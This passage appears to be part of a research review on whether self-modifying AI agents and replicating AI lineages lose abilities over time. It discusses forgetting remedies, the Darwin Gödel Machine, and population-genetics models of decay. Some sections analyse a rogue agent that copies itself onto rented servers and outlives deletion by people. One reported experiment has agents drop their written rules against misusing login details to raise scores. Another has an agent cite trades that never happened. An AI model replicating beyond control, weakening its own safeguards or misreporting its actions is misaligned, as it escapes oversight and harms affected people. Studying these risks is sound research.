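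Liu and colleagues found a way to get the benefit of replay without keeping the old examples. Their method keeps a running summary of past edits and updates it with each new one, much as someone can update an average without the old measurements if they know how many there were. In theory, the result is identical to making all the edits at once. The summary uses a fixed amount of memory, although rounding errors can build up over many edits. The method applies only to edits of the form "this input should give this output", and nobody has an equivalent for a skill such as planning.

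Another approach is to change fewer weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on beside them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical add-on has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on earlier tasks, and LoRA lost 0.6. But the LoRA model also learned less, and its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary fine-tuning.

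LoRA doesn't always prevent forgetting, either. O'Neill and colleagues used it in their main experiments, including the one in which accuracy fell to 1%. They merged each add-on into the model before training the next, so the changes accumulated in the same weights. They also tried keeping the add-ons separate and training each to use different directions from the earlier ones. This more than halved their overlap, but accuracy on the harder questions about earlier facts was about the same, at 46.7% instead of 44.4%.

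Penalizing a model for moving too far from a reference version did not help in Lin's experiments. Over three campaigns of 50 steps, the runs with a fixed penalty ended at 7%, 10% and 8%, and those without one at 6%, 75% and 22%. These scores are as noisy as the others. Lin's explanation is that each campaign used the damaged model from the previous one as its reference, so the penalty kept the model close to that damaged version. AlphaEdit has much the same weakness, since it preserves the behavior of the latest weights, including any damage.

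A lineage could avoid this by comparing each new version with the original. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), models write code that edits their own weights, then test each edit against the unedited base model on the same problems with the same random seeds. If each of ten edits lowers a score by one point, comparing each version with the previous one would show only one-point losses, which are easy to mistake for noise, while comparing the tenth version with the base model would show a ten-point loss. However, the model has to run every test twice, and the tests reveal only losses in the abilities they cover.

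Early stopping needed the least computing time of the remedies in Lin's study. A chain took about 22 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for plain REINFORCE, because the campaigns were shorter. Early stopping requires a saved copy of the best version and a score that reliably identifies it. Because the choice depends only on that score, the method could keep a version that had already lost some other ability. The model also misses anything it might have learned from longer training.

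Averaging the old and new weights would avoid most of these drawbacks, but it is unreliable. When Harmon and colleagues mixed small amounts of the original weights into two newer models, both got worse, one of them severely. A third model improved slightly overall but still forgot a moderate amount.

A lineage can also keep new knowledge out of the weights. When O'Neill and colleagues put a fact in the original model's prompt, it answered 91% of the questions correctly under lenient grading, compared with 4% without the fact. Other methods store edits in a separate memory beside the weights. In the study of vision-language models, two of these, GRACE and WISE, left unrelated answers alone, but their edits worked less well as more accumulated. A plain text file avoids that kind of interference in the weights, but the agent must find the right note each time it needs one, and the note takes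 up part of its prompt.

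## Do agents that rewrite their own code and memory get worse?

Agents that rewrite their own code and memory sometimes get worse and sometimes get much better, depending mostly on how they test each change and whether they can return to an earlier version. In most experiments, the model's weights stay fixed and the agent changes only the harness around the model, such as its notes or its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). A fixed model can't forget the way a retrained one can, but the agent can still lose abilities because the model behaves differently when its instructions and notes change.

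### How one bad entry persists

A stored note affects every later task in which the agent reads it, as well as the notes the agent writes next. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in the logs of agents that traded in a simulated market. One agent, running on the model Kimi-K3, started each episode with 20 units of an asset in a market that tended to rise. It went through five practice episodes and kept the raw logs of the earlier ones in its prompt.

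In every episode, the agent tried to sell a few units when the price looked high. It always asked for slightly more than it could get after trading costs, so none of its orders went through. It still made a small profit each time because it held its 20 units while the price rose. By the third episode its explanations mentioned "prior successful trims", and similar phrases appeared in the fourth and fifth. The logs recorded zero trading volume, so the agent had the information it needed to find the mistake.

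Another agent in the same market used SkillGrad, a method that updates a written package of skills after each episode. It noticed that its orders were not going through and wrote a rule to check every order. This was an improvement, but it didn't correct the agent's plan. A later version of the rule called for lowering the asking price when selling in a rising market, which would have helped the agent sell something it probably should have kept.

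Agents can reduce the damage by requiring more evidence before they store a rule. In this study, an agent's score is its trading returns minus penalties for breaking risk limits, and the baseline is an agent that learned nothing. On new episodes similar to the practice ones, agents that stored a rule after a single episode scored 0.46 points below the baseline. Agents that waited until two episodes supported the same rule still scored 0.04 points below it.

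In a lineage, such an entry could become harder to remove with each copy. Every descendant that acts on the false record of successful sales and happens to do well may add another entry that seems to confirm it.

### What agents lose when their tasks change

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, tested whether agents that adapt to new tasks lose their ability to do old ones. They studied four kinds of change:

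- **Workflow.** An agent for simulated customer-service work at an airline, a shop and a phone company started with a workflow built for simple requests. A language model then rewrote the workflow up to three times, using records of failed attempts at complex requests.
- **Skills.** An agent kept up to 30 written methods for solving math problems. It learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and deleted the methods it used least whenever the store was full.
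- **Weights.** Two small models trained on their own correct answers to medical questions, one subject after another.
- **Memory.** An agent kept notes on solving three kinds of math problem and then went on to take notes on geometry.

Yu and colleagues call the loss of earlier abilities capability erosion. Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution (CPE), makes each update pay for disturbing what already works. The agent chooses the new version *R* that minimizes

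error of *R* on the new tasks + *λ* · Ω(*R*, previous version)

where Ω measures how much the new version departs from the structures that supported the old abilities, and *λ* sets how much this matters. The agent ignores its old abilities if *λ* is zero, and it hardly changes at all if *λ* is very large.

In practice, Ω is a different safeguard for each kind of change. The model that rewrites the workflow also receives a summary of what the original workflow did well. The skill store merges similar methods instead of deleting useful old ones. Training penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier subjects. Notes that have proved useful several times become harder to delete or rewrite.

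The table shows how well the agents did on earlier tasks after they had adapted to new ones.

| What changed | Earlier ability | Model | Without CPE | With CPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | simple requests | GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Workflow | simple requests | GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| Skills | algebra | GPT-5 nano | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Skills | algebra | GPT-4o mini | 82.6% | 84.4% |
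| Weights | anatomy | Qwen3-0.6B | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Weights | anatomy | Llama3.2-3B | 68.9% | 70.3% |
| Memory | three kinds of math | average of two models | 81.6% | 83.3% |

These figures measure how much CPE helped, but not how much the agents had lost. For memory, Yu and colleagues also give the score before the change, 83.9%. The agents lost 2.3 points without CPE and about 0.7 with it, so CPE prevented roughly 70% of the loss. There were 200 test problems for each of six combinations of model and subject, so the loss without CPE was about 28 correct answers out of 1,200.

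The workflow result looks much larger but comes from only 68 simple requests. With GPT-5.1, the unprotected agent completed 27 of them and the protected one 35 in a single round of evaluation, so chance could explain a good part of the gap. Yu and colleagues give a plausible reason for the decline, however. Each failure on a complex request led the rewriting model to add another validation step. Each step made sense for the case that prompted it, but together they made the agent reject valid but slightly unusual requests, or give up on conversations it could have rescued. The extra steps did not help even on the complex requests they were meant for, where the protected agent scored 33.4% and the unprotected one 23.9%.

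In the skills experiment, CPE's largest gains were in number theory, where it added 2.4 and 2.6 points. The agent had learned that subject last and had nothing to forget in it yet, so CPE probably helped the agent learn as well as preventing forgetting, perhaps because merged skills are more useful than a store full of narrow ones.

Yu and colleagues also offer a general explanation. They prove that if the old and new tasks depend on the same parts of the agent, a small update in the direction that best helps the new tasks raises the error on the old ones in proportion to the square of the update's size. The sum with two weights behaved the same way. The proof assumes that the agent can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which suits weights much better than a notes file, where deleting one line can remove an ability completely. The experiments cover only a few changes of subject, so they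 don't show whether the losses would continue, level off or disappear when the old tasks came back.

### Rising averages and falling lines

An agent's average score can hide large losses in a few lineages. To look for such losses, Lin and colleagues built 1,800 sequences of five practice episodes, covering six kinds of market. In a third of the sequences, the agent practiced on one kind of market twice and then on three other kinds. They tested its skill in the first market before and after it practiced on the other three. The table shows some of the results, and its percentages are consistent with 216 comparisons per method.

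| Method | Average change in score | Comparisons in which the score fell | Average loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | −0.08 | 23.6% | 7.5 |
| SkillOpt | −0.72 | 20.8% | 12.7 |
| SkillBoost | +0.86 | 21.3% | 5.8 |
| SkillX | +0.23 | 10.6% | 2.4 |

The first row is the baseline for the others. It shows an agent that learned nothing, which still scored lower the second time in almost a quarter of comparisons because a language model does not make the same decisions every time. SkillBoost's average rose, though its score fell in a fifth of comparisons. Its worst losses were smaller than those of the agent that learned nothing, so they are poor evidence that learning did any damage.

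SkillOpt better illustrates how the average can rise while individual lines collapse. Across the whole benchmark, it scored 0.55 points above the baseline. In the retention test, its performance dropped slightly less often than the baseline's, but its worst losses were about 70% larger. Lin and colleagues attribute its poor retention to a few severe losses rather than frequent small ones. A population with many separate lines could survive such losses, but a single one might end a lineage with only one line.

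Chance also affects results through the order of events. Lin and colleagues gave the same five episodes to three learning methods in three different orders. SkillOpt finished 5.6 points above the baseline with the original order and 3.9 points below it with the order reversed. SkillBoost finished 0.2 points below the baseline with the original order and 5.9 points above it with the order reversed. Two copies of one agent could therefore have the same experiences in different orders and end up with very different abilities.

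A self-modification can also work well until the environment changes. Lin and colleagues ran one saved version of SkillBoost 50 times on each of two test episodes. In a market similar to those it had practiced on, it beat the baseline in 43 of 50 runs. When they changed how the market presented its information or which opponents traded in it, it did worse than the baseline in 48 of 50. A lineage that moves between servers would meet such changes often.

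### Choosing which changes to keep

An agent that tests its changes before keeping them should avoid much of this damage. To measure how much, Lin and colleagues had an agent write candidate versions of its skill document at each update point, and a rule then either saved one candidate or kept the current version. They compared an open rule with a safeguarded one, which could save a candidate only if it improved the score on validation episodes without lowering it on too many of them. Afterwards they tested every candidate on episodes that had not been used for selection.

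| Measure | Percentage of | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a harmful change | update points | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed an improvement | update points | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted change helped | accepted changes | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Validation agreed with the later test | comparisons of the two | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The denominator of the first two rows is an inference. Lin and colleagues class both as decision errors, and the rule makes one decision at each update point. The safeguards halved the harmful changes but did not make validation better at predicting later results. They worked mainly by accepting fewer changes, so they also rejected improvements. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the safeguards reduced harmful changes by only 3.3 points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

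The open rule gives a rough estimate of how often deliberate changes do harm. At least 12.4% of the accepted changes did damage, 9.3% helped, and most made no measurable difference. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones even though a capable model was trying to improve the agent. This supports the decay argument's premise about unguided changes, but the margin of harmful over helpful changes is much narrower than among Hintze's copying errors, all of which were fatal.

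Generating more candidates did not solve the problem. When the agent wrote four candidates instead of one, the best candidate improved by 0.5 points, but performance in altered markets fell by about 1.5 points, probably because unreliable validation makes the rule more likely to pick a lucky candidate when there are more to choose from. Adding the safeguards raised performance in the altered markets by 1.4 points, so the benefit of rejecting changes outweighed the improvements lost.

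Safeguards can also preserve a rule that no longer holds. In one case, SkillBoost wrote four new skill documents just after the market began to work in the opposite way. One raised the score on the newest episode by 12.1 points but lowered it on earlier episodes by an average of 2.9. SkillBoost rejected it for doing worse on too many of the old tests, although it had the best result under the new conditions. The other three also failed, and the agent continued without any skill document. No method in the study adapted reliably to such reversals, since no difference from the baseline was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

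### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The clearest success is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which never depends on a single lineage. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on programming problems instead.

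It starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration then goes through these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. Every archived agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature for itself.
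3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
5. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 iterations, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, did the rewriting. The model weights never changed, and the gains came from additions such as better editing tools and a way for the agent to review its own solutions.

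Zhang and colleagues also ran the system without the archive, so that each agent always built on the newest version. This version did worse than the full system. The agent on the rented server also always builds on its newest version. When a bad feature ends one branch, an archive lets other branches continue from earlier agents, but without an archive every later agent inherits the feature. The comparison shows that agents make less progress without an archive, but it does not show that they decay.

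The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive can also keep an agent that scores slightly lower than its parent, because doing so doesn't require giving up the parent. A later agent may turn the lower-scoring agent's feature into an improvement. SkillBoost's strict rule permanently rejects such a candidate.

In this system, unlike in an unchecked lineage, the programming problems have tests that the agent did not write, and the agent cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that even sophisticated systems of this kind still depend on outside benchmarks. Looking more widely, Chen and colleagues rank checks from formal proofs at the top to a system's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the checks rank higher.

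Several successors change what the system selects or what it can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. By this measure, an agent that solves 40% of the test problems and modifies its copies reliably would be a better parent than one that solves 45% but usually breaks its copies. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods, so that the standard doesn't shift too quickly. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the self-modification procedure editable, and systems of this kind have improved in more than one field. However, a bad edit can then damage the procedure needed to repair it.

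### When damage reaches the editing tools

A self-modifying agent uses its own abilities to make the next change, so damage to those abilities can raise the rate of further damage. In Muller's ratchet, by contrast, a damaged organism acquires new mutations at the same rate as a healthy one.

Suppose an agent makes one change per generation, and 10% of its changes harm its ability to edit its own code. If the rate stayed at 10%, five harmful changes would take 50 generations on average. If each harmful change instead multiplied the rate by 1.5, the rate would rise from 10% to 15%, then to about 23%, 34% and 51%. The average waits would be 10, 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and 2.0 generations, so the fifth harmful change would arrive after about 26 generations. Mutational meltdown also speeds up, but only after the population begins to shrink, whereas this acceleration could happen in a single agent.

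The feedback can make later agents better or worse. In another version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the modifications, so improvements in editing skill never helped produce the next agent. This version did worse than the full system, which suggests that agents made better changes as they improved. If an agent got worse, its changes would probably get worse too.

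The Darwin Gödel Machine was unlikely to keep getting worse, because it discards every agent that can no longer edit code. Its frozen model also limits the damage, since a bad tool can hinder the model but not reduce its knowledge of programming. An agent that also retrained its model would lose that protection.

Milder damage could still go undetected. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that does better on programming problems is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a programming task. But Polyglot tasks, for example, mostly involve writing a solution in a single file, whereas an agent's own code may be spread over many. An agent could therefore get better at the test while getting worse at keeping the parts of its own code consistent with each other.

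An agent that deletes a slow test also gets worse at judging its later changes, some of which may affect the remaining tests. In the trading study, validation agreed with later results only about 56% of the time even when the model was intact, so a lineage that relied on similar checks would have little accuracy to lose.

### What a small error can do over time

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves that a self-modifying agent can lose almost all of its performance over time even if each of its decisions is nearly perfect. Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals.

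In the model, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and values a reward one step later at *γ* times as much, where *γ* is less than 1. The most it can expect to receive is therefore 1/(1 − *γ*), or 100 if *γ* is 0.99. The agent is imperfect in that its choices may fall short of the best one by up to *ε*. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, the most it can have lost, compared with an agent that didn't modify itself, is

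min( *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − *γ*) )

up to a constant factor. The first term grows exponentially until it reaches the second, which means that the agent has lost everything it could have gained.

The formula follows from discounting, which shrinks a loss at step *t* to *γ*^(*t*−1) of its size when viewed from the first step. An agent that accepts a loss of *ε* now will therefore accept a change that loses *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1) at step *t*. An agent that can modify itself can lock in this bad choice early, while the loss still seems negligible, whereas one that cannot would choose again at step *t*.

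With *γ* at 0.99 and *ε* at 0.01, which is a ten-thousandth of the maximum, the possible loss is:

| Step | Possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 1.5 |
| 800 | 31 |
| 920 | 100 |

Cutting *ε* to a tenth, so that the agent decides more carefully, delays the earliest possible total loss by only about 230 steps. Making the agent more patient helps much more. If *γ* is 0.999 and *ε* is still a ten-thousandth of the maximum, total loss becomes possible only after about 9,200 steps.

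The loss in the theorem grows because the agent discounts the future, and the exponential growth disappears as *γ* approaches 1. The formula does not model a damaged agent making worse changes. The theorem therefore mainly concerns short-sighted agents, and it would apply to the agent on the rented server if that agent deleted a backup to save this week's storage costs.

The result from Tětek and colleagues is also a worst case. It assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that no human can correct it, and that its errors may always be as large as *ε* allows and fall in the most damaging place. They stress that real agents need not do this badly. If an agent's errors were random, many would be harmless, and an agent that could restore an earlier version might undo a bad change.

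The loss does not grow with time when it comes only from slightly wrong goals, a slightly wrong picture of the world, or slightly wrong discounting. An agent with only these flaws still chooses perfectly by its own standards, so it never makes a change that it expects to regret. But the loss can still be large. With *γ* at 0.99, an agent whose predictions are off by 1% can lose 99.5 of the possible 100 in the worst case, whether or not it modifies itself. Any real agent would have several flaws at once, and Tětek and colleagues show that the exponential loss becomes possible again if imperfect choice is one of them.

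## How much selection would prevent the decay?

Selection would nearly stop the decay in a population of 1,000 independently varying systems if each harmful change reduced its carrier's number of descendants by a fifth and one such change arose for every two descendants. A population of 20 would decay quickly under the same conditions. To prevent this, it would need fewer harmful changes, a reliable test that removes damaged copies, or enough improvements to offset the damage.

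### Population size and harm per change

The ratchet turns slowly only when *n₀*·*s* is well above 1, where *n₀* = *N*·e^(−*U*/*s*) is the average number of undamaged members. With *U* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, *n₀*·*s* is about 16 for 1,000 systems. For 20 systems, *n₀* is about 1.6, so *n₀*·*s* is only 0.3.

| Harmful changes per descendant (*U*) | Harm per change (*s*) | *n₀*·*s* for *N* = 20 | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 100,000 |
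|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 3.7 | 371 |
| 0.13 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 104 | 10,400 |
| 0.13 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 386 | 38,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 16 | 1,640 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 184 | 18,400 |

Products between 1 and 10 delay the loss without preventing it, as in the simulations by Heinzel and colleagues, where the product was 1.8.

At *U* = 0.5, increasing the population from 1,000 to 100,000 systems multiplies the product by 100, while raising the harm per change from 5% to 20% multiplies it by about 7,000. Very mild damage accumulates even in large populations. If the harm per change is 1% and *U* is 0.13, the product for 100,000 systems is only 0.002.

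Even in a population that has stopped the ratchet, harmful changes reduce average fitness to e^(−*U*) times that of an undamaged member. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) calls this reduction the mutational load. It is 12% when *U* is 0.13 and 39% when *U* is 0.5.

### How many descendants each system needs

A population of any size also dies out if *R*·e^(−*U*) is below 1, where *R* is the number of working descendants an undamaged system leaves when no harmful changes occur.

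*U* is unknown for AI lineages, so this example uses a rate from Lin and colleagues, whose trading agents accepted a harmful change at 12.4% of update points. If 12.4% of descendants carry at least one harmful change, 87.6% carry none. That share equals e^(−*U*) when changes arise independently, so *U* is −ln 0.876, or about 0.13. *R* must then exceed 1/0.876, or about 1.14, which means that 100 undamaged systems would have to set up about 115 descendants per generation.

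The borrowed rate rests on several assumptions:

- **Each generation contains one update.** If it contained ten, only 27% of descendants would escape damage, *U* would be 1.3, and *R* would have to exceed 3.8.
- **Whatever harms trading also harms replication.** The trading agents never copied themselves, and many faults that lose money in a market would not stop an agent from renting a server.
- **Each measured loss was real.** An agent's results vary between runs, so some harmless changes may have looked harmful.
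- **The weights stay fixed.** An agent that also retrained its model could do further damage.

Some of these errors would raise *U* and others would lower it, so 0.13 could be much too high or much too low. The 0.5 is a higher rate included for comparison.

An *R* of 1.14 is a low requirement for software. An agent that can pay for two more servers already exceeds it, unless people find and delete the copies. But a lineage that met the requirement could still lose abilities through the ratchet.

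### What a reliable test costs

A lineage can create its own selection by testing each child and keeping it only if it scores no worse than its parent. But scores vary by chance, so the test will pass some damaged children and fail some sound ones.

Suppose that a version solves about half of *n* tasks. The standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance variation, is √(0.25/*n*). If the parent and the child take separate test sets, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference between them is

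√(0.5/*n*)

Distinguishing a 2-point drop from chance at two standard errors requires a standard error of 1 point, or 0.01. The variance, 0.5/*n*, must then be 0.0001, so each version needs 5,000 tasks. At ten minutes per task, testing one version would take a single machine about 35 days.

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks, and detecting a 1-point drop takes 20,000. At two standard errors, the smallest detectable drop is 6.3 points with 500 tasks and 22 points with 40.

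Actual agents vary about as much as the formula suggests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs of the whole benchmark. According to an analysis cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on the same benchmark takes about nine runs, or 4,500 attempts, and a 1-point gain takes about 36 runs, or 18,000 attempts. Those runs repeat the same tasks instead of using new ones, so the close agreement with 5,000 and 20,000 is partly luck.

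Giving parent and child the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks a test needs, because only tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better. If they differ on 10% of tasks, a test needs about 1,000 tasks instead of 5,000. But an agent that solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next will often differ from an exact copy of itself. If both versions had a 50% chance of solving each task, they would differ on half of them, and using the same tasks would not reduce the number needed.

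### How wrong decisions add up

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes to itself. Ten raise its score by 2 points, 30 lower it by 2 points, and 60 do nothing. If the agent kept every change without testing it, it would lose 40 points in total.

With 40 tasks, the standard error is 11 points, so a 2-point change is hard to detect. The agent accepts 57% of good changes and 43% of bad ones, so it keeps about 6 good changes and 13 bad ones, and its score falls by about 14 points. With 500 tasks, it accepts 74% of good changes and 26% of bad ones, and its score stays almost the same.

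A stricter rule keeps a child only if it beats its parent by two standard errors. The table compares the total change in score under both rules, ignoring ties:

| Tasks per version | Keep if no worse | Keep only if clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| no test | −40 | −40 |
| 40 | −14 | −0.2 |
| 500 | −1 | +1.5 |
| 5,000 | +18 | +10 |

With few test tasks, the strict rule prevents decay mainly by rejecting almost everything. At 500 tasks, it accepts only about 9% of the good changes. The loose rule does better at 5,000 tasks because the test is then accurate enough for the lineage to accept small gains. A lineage that can run only small tests should therefore change very little.

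Whether the score rises or falls also depends on the ratio of bad changes to good ones. Under the loose rule, the score falls if that ratio exceeds 1.3 to 1 with 40 tasks, 2.8 to 1 with 500, or 43 to 1 with 5,000. The safeguards that Lin and colleagues added to their trading agents involved a similar trade-off, reducing the share of the available improvement that the agents captured from 69% to 47%.

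*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the damage a loose acceptance rule can do. Small language models kept any rewrite of their instructions that raised their score on 40 reused math problems. In runs where no real improvement was available, they accepted 13 to 21 changes each. A separate check on 120 problems found that 72% to 100% of these changes did not help. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

ZayxShawn's alternative treats each proposed change as a bet with a starting stake of 1. The stake grows by half when the new version solves a problem that the old one failed, and shrinks by half when the reverse happens. The agent accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. A change that doesn't help has at most a one-in-twenty chance of being accepted, however long the test runs. In runs without real improvements, the models accepted almost nothing and kept their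 original scores. In other runs, ZayxShawn planted one large improvement, and the models found it.

The results come from a single-author preprint on models of up to 3 billion parameters that changed only their instructions. The one-in-twenty limit applies to each change separately, so a lineage that tried 100 useless changes could still accept up to five on average. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by giving each successive change a smaller allowance for error. Allowances of 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, for example, never add up to more than 5%, however many changes are tried. But later improvements then need ever stronger evidence. The method has also not been proven safe for an agent that learns to propose changes that exploit the test.

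Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidates favors lucky ones, as it probably did for the trading agents. If four equally good candidates each take a 40-task test, the highest score will be about 8 percentage points too high on average. *SAGE* (2026) identifies this problem and finds that rules based on average scores allow permanent losses. Its method therefore compares versions task by task and penalizes losses more heavily than it rewards gains.

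### Comparing with the parent or with the original

Comparing each child with its parent misses damage that built up earlier, as it does for a model that edits its own weights. In the ratchet model, the comparison reduces *U* but leaves *s* at zero for every fault that gets through. If every harmful change lowers performance by 2 points and 12.4% of children carry one, a 500-task comparison under the loose rule reduces that share to about 7% among surviving children.

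Selection in Haigh's model works differently, since a harmful change lowers its carrier's fitness in every generation. A lineage could reproduce this by requiring each system, in each generation, to score at least as well as an undamaged version on a fresh test. With 500 tasks, an undamaged system would pass 50% of the time and one with a 2-point fault 26% of the time. The fault therefore costs about 47% of the expected descendants, which makes *s* about 0.47. For 20 systems, the ratchet condition becomes:

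| Tasks per test | *s* for a 2-point fault | *n₀*·*s* at *U* = 0.13 | *n₀*·*s* at *U* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 7.2 | 3.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 17 | 11 |

Twenty systems could slow the ratchet a great deal, provided they could run the tests and still had an undamaged version to compare with. But half of the undamaged systems would also fail each time. If the lineage deleted every system that failed, the minimum *R* would double, from 1.14 to about 2.3 at the lower rate and from 1.65 to about 3.3 at the higher one.

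### Abilities outside the test

None of this selection protects abilities that no test covers and that do not affect replication, because *s* is zero for them.

Suppose that a lineage has 50 untested abilities and that harmful changes arise at a rate of 0.13 per generation, each destroying one of the 50 at random. Each ability then has a 0.26% chance of breaking per generation. The average system would have lost 23% of its abilities after 100 generations and 73% after 500. A large population might still have some members with each ability, while the members of a small one would tend to lose the same abilities.

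Testing can also speed up the loss of untested abilities. In the *Masked Erosion* experiments (So, Liu and Long, 2026), agents had several overlapping written rules against misusing other people's login details. A program proposed deleting one rule per generation, and the agent accepted the deletion if the new version did well enough on 40 tasks. Because the remaining rules usually prevented any misuse, most deletions barely changed the results.

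When an agent accepted any higher-scoring version, it accepted 48% of the deletions, about what chance would produce. With a paired significance test, it accepted 4%. Five of the six lineages under the simple rule ended without adequate protection, compared with none of the six under the significance test.

The significance test worked much less well when the rules slowed the agent down. In a second environment, a simulated service for clearing old files, deleting a rule often raised the score because the agent then had more time for its task. Across all recorded decisions, the significance test let through 46 of 92 deletions that clearly raised the score, compared with 9 of 292 others. Using more tasks per test made this worse. When a rule lowered task success by 15 points, all six lineages that used 20-task tests kept their protection, and all six that used 40-task tests lost it. A larger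 test detects smaller gains, so an agent can use it to remove anything that lowers the score even slightly and has no measured benefit.

The loss may show only when conditions change. One of the resulting agents misused login details in 2.5% of runs with its original model, but in 57.5% of runs with a weaker one. An agent that retrains or compresses its model could itself cause a similar change.

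Testing one ability may indirectly protect others. A test of code repair also covers reading error messages, because the agent must read them to repair code. But sharing parts can also hurt an ability under weaker selection. In the evolutionary models of *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, if every mutation affects every function, a function under weak selection keeps falling further behind one under strong selection, even while both improve. If mutations affect functions separately, the ratio between the two stabilizes. By analogy, a lineage that retrains its weights may develop more uneven abilities than one that edits separate files, though nobody seems to have tested this.

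The test also needs correct answers from outside the population. Gilestro simulated 60 agents for 80 generations, scoring them only on how much they agreed with one another, and they converged on a poor shared answer. Gilestro notes that this follows from the scoring rule, but a rogue population whose members graded each other's work would face the same problem.

### How many improvements balance the damage

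The ratchet calculations assume that no change ever helps. If some do, fitness falls only when the average loss from new changes outweighs what selection adds. Gerrish, Colato and Sniegowski (2012), in *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection*, write the condition for decline as

*U* × (average net harm per change) > variance of fitness

Here *U* counts all changes, including helpful ones. Harris starts from an equation with the same two terms. If *U* is 0.5 and each change lowers fitness by 5%, the left side is 0.025. If half of a group of 20 systems carry one more such change than the others, the variance is only about 0.0006, a fortieth of the amount needed to prevent decay. Variance normally rises as damage accumulates unevenly, which strengthens selection, but population size limits the rise.

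If the average change improves fitness, fitness can't fall over the long run at any *U*. Gerrish and colleagues consider such an average very unlikely in organisms because there are far more ways to damage something complex than to improve it. An AI that designs its own changes might be able to make changes that help on average.

But a population can avoid decay even when its average change is harmful, because selection spreads improvements and removes much of the damage. In *Rare beneficial mutations can halt Muller's ratchet*, Goyal, Balick and colleagues (2011) calculated the share of beneficial changes needed to offset the harmful ones, assuming both have effects of the same size. When *N*·*s* is about 1,000 and *U*/*s* is about 8, 2% is enough. Without beneficial changes, the ratchet would turn fast in such a population, since *n₀*·*s* is about 0.3.

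Such a small share is enough because most harmful changes happen to members whose lines would have died out anyway. The outcome depends on whether the best class disappears by chance before one of its members improves. If the class doubles in size, it becomes less likely to disappear and produces twice as many improvements.

One of their examples is a virus with the same *U* as the trading agents, about 0.13, and an *s* of about 0.08. The required share for this virus is 2% in a population of 100 and 0.2% in a population of 200. These figures fit an experiment in which the virus's fitness levelled off at a height that depended on population size. The required share is higher in smaller populations, and approaches one half when selection is very weak compared with the rate of change.

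Goyal and colleagues also argue that the balance is stable, because compensating changes become more common as fitness falls. A declining AI lineage might level off in the same way if it could still recognize a repair, but it is hard to tell from their analysis how low that level would be.

Melissa and Desai (2023), in *A dynamical limit to evolutionary adaptation*, allow gains and losses to differ in size. They measure selection by *γ* = *T*·*s*, where *T* is about half the average number of generations since two random members shared an ancestor. The number of beneficial changes per harmful one at which fitness stays level is

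(*γ_d* · e^(−*γ_d*)) / (*γ_b* · e^(*γ_b*))

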